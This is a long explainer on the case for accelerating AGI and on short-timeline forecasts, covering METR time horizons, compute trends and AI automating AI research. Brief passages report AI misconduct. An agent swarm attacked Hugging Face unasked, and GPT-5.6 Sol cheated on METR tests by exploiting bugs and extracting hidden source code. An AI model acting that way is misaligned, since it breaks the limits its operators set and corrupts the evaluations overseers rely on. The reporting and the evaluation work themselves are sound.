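# Short AI Timelines and the Case for Accelerating AGI

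## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The case for accelerating artificial general intelligence is that advanced AI would save and enrich so many lives that society should have it sooner, or at least should not hold back the companies building it. Investors, philosophers and AI researchers made several versions of this argument between 2022 and 2026, largely in reply to people who wanted governments to slow or stop the work because they thought it might cause human extinction. The versions overlap but do not all recommend the same thing.

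Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when a stated level of AI will exist. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Accelerating AI means making advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would.

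Writers on this subject often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) declines to define either term precisely, saying that his reasoning does not depend on where the line between them falls. Treating them as the same can still mislead, because many forecasts concern AGI, while in Bostrom's account the greatest benefits, such as the reversal of ageing, come from superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives years after AGI, even an accurate forecast of AGI would be years too early for those benefits.

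### The premises

Without the rhetoric, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI could arrive within years.
2. If it goes well, it will bring very large gains in health and income.
3. Without it those gains would come much later, so delay forgoes them.
4. Delay would reduce the danger too little to be worth that loss.
5. So society should not slow AI development, and perhaps should speed it up.

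Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. Without it, the patient has some months to live, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of death on the table, but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that humanity is in the same position because about 170,000 people already die every day, so refusing the operation does not make anyone safe. He thinks this comparison is better than the one critics of AI development make to Russian roulette, a game that a sensible person declines to play. His comparison also leaves room for delay, since a patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon.

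How long to wait is the business of premise 4, which carries most of the weight. Suppose that a year's delay forgoes benefits worth C, that a catastrophe would destroy value worth L, and that the extra year of safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δp. Then the delay is worth having when

Δp × L > C.

People disagree about all three quantities, and L depends on ethics as much as on fact, so two people can agree on every forecast and still give opposite advice. Someone who counts only people now alive will set L at their remaining lives, including the very long lives a good outcome might give them. Someone who also counts all future generations will set L enormously higher, and then even a tiny Δp justifies waiting.

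The weaker form of the conclusion is that society has a reason not to slow down if a year's delay would do more harm than good. The stronger form, that speeding up is justified, also requires that a year of benefits outweigh the danger added by losing a year of safety work, and that there be a practical way to speed up.

### Which premise critics deny

Forecasters who put AGI decades away deny premise 1. This does little direct damage to the conclusion, since a cure that arrives in 2059 instead of 2060 still prevents a year's deaths, but it weakens premise 3, that the gains depend on AGI. Bostrom points out that on long timelines, ordinary medicine or narrower AI is more likely to produce effective anti-ageing treatment first, and people who expected such treatment could wait much longer for a safe AGI.

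Hardly anyone denies premise 2, because it includes the condition "if it goes well". One exception is Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who according to Fortune (2023) sees no positive use for generative AI. The same article contains a more common objection, to premise 3, which questions whether anyone is seriously asking to slow AI in science and medicine. If governments restrained only the most general and powerful systems and left medical AI alone, a delay would forgo fewer cures. In a partial reply, Bostrom doubts that systems short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since most new treatments must go through long trials and then take years to reach the whole world. But trials and distribution would also delay a superintelligence's discoveries, unless it found ways around them, so his reply reduces the benefits of building AGI sooner as well as those of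 narrow AI.

Most critics dispute premise 4. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. On Bostrom's reading, even they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. They can accept the promised benefits and still reject the conclusion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is far less pessimistic, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

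Other critics object to the values in the argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström (2026) protests that Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, though many of them care about future generations. He also argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes a step that could kill everybody, and Bostrom does not mention consent. Bostrom states his restriction openly and leaves the wider view for later work, but Häggström regards that as a way of publishing a reckless conclusion while keeping the freedom to disown it. The charge is harsh, but it contains a fair warning that the result holds only for readers who accept the restriction and is easy to quote without mentioning it.

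None of these disputes is about premise 1 alone. A short timeline by itself supports neither speed nor caution, because it brings both the cures and the danger closer. Either conclusion also requires comparing Δp × L with C. Lifland, who belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and takes seriously the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Bostrom works through cases in which AGI is five, ten or twenty years away, and finds that in many of them people now alive would be better off if it arrived earlier than the default date.

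### Four policies that go by one name

People use the word acceleration for at least four policies, and the argument from forgone benefits does not support them equally.

The most literal form of acceleration is to push AI along faster than the market would, for instance with subsidies or public investment in power plants and data centres. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, and takes it to show that innovation in a market is a kind of philanthropy. One could go further than he does and argue that firms have too little reason to invest if 98% of the benefit goes to others, which is a standard argument for subsidy. But the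 same logic applies to harm. A company whose system caused a catastrophe would bear only a small part of the harm, so the market might equally be moving too fast.

Opposing new restraints is a more modest policy. Someone can support it without any opinion about the ideal pace, simply because they believe regulators would make things worse. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) reason this way in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that society is a chaotic system, and that central authorities see only part of it and understand it through crude models, so markets that try many things at once will adapt better than any plan. Bostrom starts from a quite different position and lists ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers, or a short halt might harden into a permanent ban. These are reasons to oppose a pause even if premise 4 is false, because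 trying to bring about a delay might be a mistake even if a delay without side effects would be worth having.

Bostrom's models often favour a different policy: move quickly until AGI exists, then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system, so the months just after its completion are worth more than the same months earlier. Because the pause is a restraint, anyone who opposes every restraint cannot consistently support this policy. Its supporters have to explain who would hold the system back when it is most valuable to its owner.

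Finally, governments and companies may build fast to beat a rival. This reason doesn't depend on AI finding cures, since a state that expected little good from AI could still fear that an enemy would get it first. Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown in September 2026 on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". But winning a race depends on staying ahead, not on finishing by a particular date, and slowing the other side can also protect a lead. Amodei wants to do this. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he backs limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with stronger protection against the theft of AI models. Someone who cares only about winning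 could even welcome a joint slowdown, provided each side could verify that the other was complying.

### How the position developed

The earliest of these movements, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began with an argument from thermodynamics rather than from lives saved. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, dates its public launch to a May 2022 post by Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous Twitter user. In notes published two months later, Jezos and bayeslord claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy and copy itself. They see evolution as a special case of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. Capitalism, in their view, is also a form of intelligence, because it directs resources to whoever can use them to make civilization grow. They conclude that people should help this process along rather than try to slow it. They profess no particular allegiance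 to biological life, and expect intelligence to move to other materials in order to spread to the stars.

The last step of this reasoning is the weak one, because even if physics favours an outcome, that gives nobody a reason to want it. Physics also favours the decay of every living body, and doctors are right to resist it. The e/acc notes also can't replace the argument from forgone cures, because a reader who wants AI to keep existing people alive has no reason to be indifferent to machines replacing those people.

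In a manifesto of October 2023, Andreessen added a claim about deaths to the enthusiasm for growth, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He names Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his outlook, but he insists that the machines serve people. He expects AI to prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he calls it a form of murder to allow such deaths by blocking the AI that would have prevented them. He thus asserts premises 2 and 3 in their strongest form. He leaves out premise 4, because he does not weigh the danger and instead lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among enemy ideas. Fortune immediately asked about the lives that AI might end, but the manifesto contains no estimate of them.

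A year later, in 2024, Amodei gave a much fuller account of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into about a decade, with some of the largest gains in medicine. The essay supports premise 2 but does not call for haste. Amodei says he focuses on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He also says that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks.

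In 2025, Matthew Barnett challenged the moral case for delaying AI. He argued that people now alive have strong reason to want AI sooner unless they think it quite likely to kill them, and that those who favour delay for the sake of the far future tend to assume, without much argument, that a civilization of AIs would be worth less than a human one. Bostrom's paper followed in 2026 and surprised many readers, including Häggström, because Bostrom had done as much as anyone to make existential risk a subject of study. He still did not think AI was safe, but he was now asking what is best for people who exist rather than for all possible future people. He adds that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations".

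Amodei moved the other way in the same year. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), summarized it as a warning of civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well. Häggström still counted the essay as accelerationist, because Amodei insisted on pressing ahead with more capable systems. By 12 September that description no longer fitted. Financial Express, in *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), reported that Amodei wrote "we must slow the pace" and that the heads of rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, publicly agreed.

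In the September essay, Amodei repeats that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness for which a cure came a few years later. But he no longer accepts premise 4. He explains that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. They can learn a great deal from current models, so extra time is now more valuable. Bostrom gives a similar reason for a late pause, but he places the valuable period after the arrival of AGI, while Amodei places it before.

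Even in his new position, Amodei opposes a moratorium. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on how carefully people build it.

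He says two developments changed his mind. First, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Second, he writes, AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors.

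## Why do some people expect transformative AI within years?

People who expect transformative AI soon mostly argue from trends. AI systems complete longer tasks each year, AI companies keep buying more computing power, and AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. Automated research gets the most attention because it could speed up the other trends.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

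METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described the best known of these trends in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper tracks each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

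METR describes the method in an online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers start with a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that have clear instructions and results a computer can check. They pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where they have no reliable times, they use estimates. They then run the AI system six times on every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally they fit a curve that predicts the system's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. It has the form

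p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance at every task of that length. The human times are for skilled newcomers to a project, such as freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

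The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which released a new version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), who took it from METR's tracker in April for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, there is only a lower bound.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
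|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | after |
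| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | none usable | after |

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The last column matters because figures from before and after this correction are not directly comparable. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12 hours by Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, for example, compares a corrected figure with an uncorrected one.

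The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the starting year. In its January release, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the new test, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Under the old test, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. In June 2026, Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

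To turn these rates into dates, take 16 hours as the starting point. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long and so about 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about 7 doublings. Counting from April 2026:

| If the horizon doubles every | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (early 2027) | 20 months (end of 2027) |
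| 4 months | 14 months (mid-2027) | 28 months (August 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (spring 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

Even the timeline in the slow row is short by the standards of most policy, which is why the trend persuades people. But the 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and METR warns that measurements above it are unreliable because too few of its tasks are hard enough for the best models to fail. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date moves one doubling closer. Requiring a higher success rate moves the dates later. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, two doublings behind the 50% figure. Reaching a given horizon at 80% success would therefore take eight months longer if horizons double every four months, or fourteen months longer if they double every seven.

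People who extrapolated the older trend have so far tended to forecast too little progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee explains that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making their software forecasts, the employee thought they were much too conservative. METR's central estimate reached 12 hours by February with Opus 4.6, though the interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to tell whether that was a real jump or noise.

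Because METR's test now reveals little about the strongest models, forecasters also use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every three and a half to four and a half months, close to what METR and Anthropic found. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because both methods rely on tasks that are easy to score.

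The trend also doesn't directly measure progress in most jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in activities beyond software, such as self-driving and operating a computer, but from very different starting levels. The researchers expect horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Getting from month-long software projects to transformative AI therefore requires a further assumption, either that other kinds of work follow the same curve a few years behind, or that progress in software is enough by itself because AI researchers use software to build better AI.

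### Why the trend might continue

An upward trend is more believable when its causes are known. AI developers train models with more computing power each year, and they also find ways to get more out of the same computing power. These gains multiply. If a company has four times as many chips and its methods need half as much computation for the same result, it can train as if it had eight times as many chips.

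Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months (with a range of five to 14 months), which makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Together, the two trends increase effective computing power 11- to 14-fold a year, or seven- to 26-fold using the ends of the ranges. These estimates predate the recent shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so they are a better guide to the long-term trend than to growth in 2026.

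Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, but it can for a while if customers pay for it, and for now they do. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026. He points out that more revenue pays for more computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue.

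Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of total revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. When Anthropic was small, its growth hardly affected the total, but if the two were the same size, total revenue would grow nearly sevenfold even though neither had sped up. Todd thinks the crucial question is whether Anthropic can keep growing at close to its old rate now that it is large. If it can't, revenue growth will slow, and so will growth in the money available for chips.

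The recent speed of progress may also not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses the new trend to support a median forecast of AGI in about three years, but expects the trend to slow in 2026 or 2027. A company can expand reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing budget only until reinforcement learning takes up a large part of that budget. After that, the two can grow only at about the same rate. On this account, the 89-day doubling time partly reflected a one-off gain from moving resources to a better use, and the seven-month rate may be a safer guide to the years after it.

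### AI systems that do AI research

The case for the shortest timelines depends more on how much research the AI systems do than on how many chips companies can buy. Until recently, almost all the evidence came from the companies' own measurements, and they have an interest in appearing ahead.

Anthropic made the fullest case in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. By its own count, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

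Its tests of research skill are more informative because successive models can take the same test. In one of them, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it would be wrong to expect similar gains in real training, but the difference between two models eleven months apart is still striking.

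In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap caused by the weak supervisor was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

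Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude was becoming useful for spotting mistakes, but its judgement was still well short of a good researcher's.

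In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic estimated the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and they still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

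The company updated these figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also notes. The same article reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, though some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent.

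METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first detailed outside check. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). They would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

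The main estimate, from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. One explanation METR offers for the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so some of its later acceleration was catching up.

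METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, and would be moving about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the change. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers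 how to go faster.

### How a feedback loop could shorten the wait

Suppose AGI is six years away at the old pace of research. If research now goes twice as fast, AGI is three years away. If better AI then doubles the pace again each year, the first year brings two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the second brings four, so AGI arrives after two years. The final stage, when AI systems design and build their successors without people, is called recursive self-improvement.

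The example assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up research by enough to produce the next one at least as quickly. That can fail, since the remaining ideas may get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Research can also get stuck on whatever AI is unable to do. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes

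1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. Making 90% of the work ten times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 5.3. Doing that 90% instantly would still only give a factor of ten.

AI can speed up individual researchers far more than it speeds up their company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal polls that they were about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the polls were accurate, a twelvefold gain on slightly more than half of the work would only double the overall pace, which is about what METR estimates.

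The same formula shows why people worry about the last few tasks. If automated tasks run twelve times faster, raising their share from 50% to 90% increases the overall pace from about 1.8 times to 5.7 times the original. Anthropic adds that research taste may be another skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. It also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is already good at. Paradigm-changing ideas are years apart, so the loop could speed up without AI having any of them.

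Anthropic and OpenAI both say computing power could still limit progress after AI has taken over most of the labour. Experiments need chips, and more capable AI researchers would compete for the same ones. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in computing power, algorithms or data over the next twelve months. It said it was not confident in that view, which had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

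Even a complete feedback loop in AI research would not immediately bring transformative AI. Anthropic expects automated researchers' skills to carry over to other sciences, but it notes that learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the researcher. The feedback argument therefore gives more reason to expect very capable AI soon than to expect its effects soon.

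### Forecasts with dates

Some forecasters give specific dates. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data on its own automation and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The second date is much less well supported than the first, because the data cover only a few months of very rapid growth and the automated share of work often rises quickly in the middle and slowly near the end.

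The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. As Naam describes it, by late 2026 AI completes software tasks that would take people months, and by the end of 2027 it completes tasks that would take them more than a year. These dates apply only to tasks of the kind METR uses, and *AI 2027* acknowledges that real work might be considerably harder. The dates also assume a fast takeoff, in which AI that can write code quickly speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The scenario illustrates one way events could go and is not a median forecast. The group has since revised its forecasts, but Naam still counts the recent ones among those that expect runaway progress fairly soon.

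By November 2026, AI research had sped up sooner than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, but the tasks AI could handle were shorter than predicted. Mowshowitz considers a doubling of the pace of research to be several months ahead of the scenario. Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the strongest models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about a quarter of a working month. Naam thinks even that is far too high for real research, where he calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

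## Why do others expect it later?

People who expect transformative AI later mostly accept the measurements behind the fast forecasts. But they doubt that success on tidy software tasks carries over to ordinary work, that companies can keep adding computing power at the present rate, or that AI can take over the hard parts of research. Some think today's kind of AI can't become AGI. Some of these objections would add much more time to the forecasts than others.

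### Reliability and very long tasks

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. An accountant who got half their accounts wrong would be fired. If a project has ten stages and each goes right 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds only about 35% of the time.

METR's own curve implies a much shorter horizon under a stricter standard of reliability. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as Naam's figures for Mythos Preview suggest, then β in the curve's formula is 1. Assuming the curve keeps its shape, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would reach 90% only on tasks of under two hours, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. But by the same arithmetic, reliability alone moves the dates by only a few years. Going from 50% to 99% on tasks of a given length takes about 6.6 doublings of the horizon, which is a little over two years if it doubles every four months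 and nearly four years if it doubles every seven. Reliability matters even less where a computer can check the result, because a failed attempt then wastes only computing time.

METR's shortage of very long tasks is a more serious difficulty, because it makes the results for the best models depend on how METR treats a handful of runs. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

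| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest reading is at least 23 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate. METR considers none of the three robust. Using other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Anyone who now extrapolates the trend is therefore relying partly on points that were estimated using the trend. This should also reduce confidence in forecasts of slow progress.

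Naam adds that any test a computer can score favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. He finds that the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. A constant gap between tests and real work would only postpone the forecast dates, but a widening gap would mean that the trend does not track progress on real work. But his evidence covers only four months, and it would understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks as the models improved.

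Some of the best-known forecasters with short timelines concede part of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his four-month doubling time, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder to measure.

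### Power, chips and money

If the cost of the largest training runs kept rising 2.4-fold a year, it would grow 80-fold in five years and more than 6,000-fold in ten. Developers would run short of electricity, chips or investors long before then. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) discuss the possibility that AI research will "run out of GDP", meaning the economy will not grow fast enough to pay for it. They also point to local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

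The philosopher Toby Ord argues that models learn much less per unit of computing power from reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains, than from predicting text. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, but one that practises long tasks may work for hours before it finds out whether it succeeded. This training also takes more computing power as the tasks get longer.

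If a shortage stopped computing power from growing entirely while algorithms kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, progress would fall to about 40% of its former pace, because more computing power has supplied roughly 60% of the growth in effective computing power. A four-month doubling time would become about ten months, and AI would reach a horizon of one working year around the start of 2032 instead of in August 2028.

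That estimate may be too optimistic, because better algorithms also depend on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments, rather than final training runs, used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. They also cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms paid off mainly in larger models. If so, a chip shortage would slow both sources of progress. But a complete halt is an extreme assumption while the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year and customers are paying for more.

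### Are language models the wrong route?

A wrong method could stop progress short of AGI, whereas a shortage of chips would only slow it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, is the best-known defender of the view that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. He argues that people and animals learn how the world works largely by watching it and acting in it. In his view, a system that learns to predict text lacks the internal model of the world it would need to plan.

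Many researchers share some of this doubt. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. In the survey, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% said current methods are enough. Yet 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore hold both views, so people who think a breakthrough is necessary don't always think it is far off. The sample is small, however, and the survey's definition of AGI is fairly easy to meet.

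Recent results in mathematics count against the broadest versions of LeCun's claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in a form a computer can check. If text prediction and practice can produce that, the method can do more than repeat what people have already written. But mathematics needs no experience of the physical world, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the same systems could run a hospital ward or a building site, where LeCun's argument is strongest.

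### How strong is the research loop?

If AI research speeds itself up enough, the shortages and missing ideas matter less, because AI systems can look for ways round them. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how much would be enough. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps progressing faster and faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. In their simplest calibrated model, this happens when

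r × u × c > 1.

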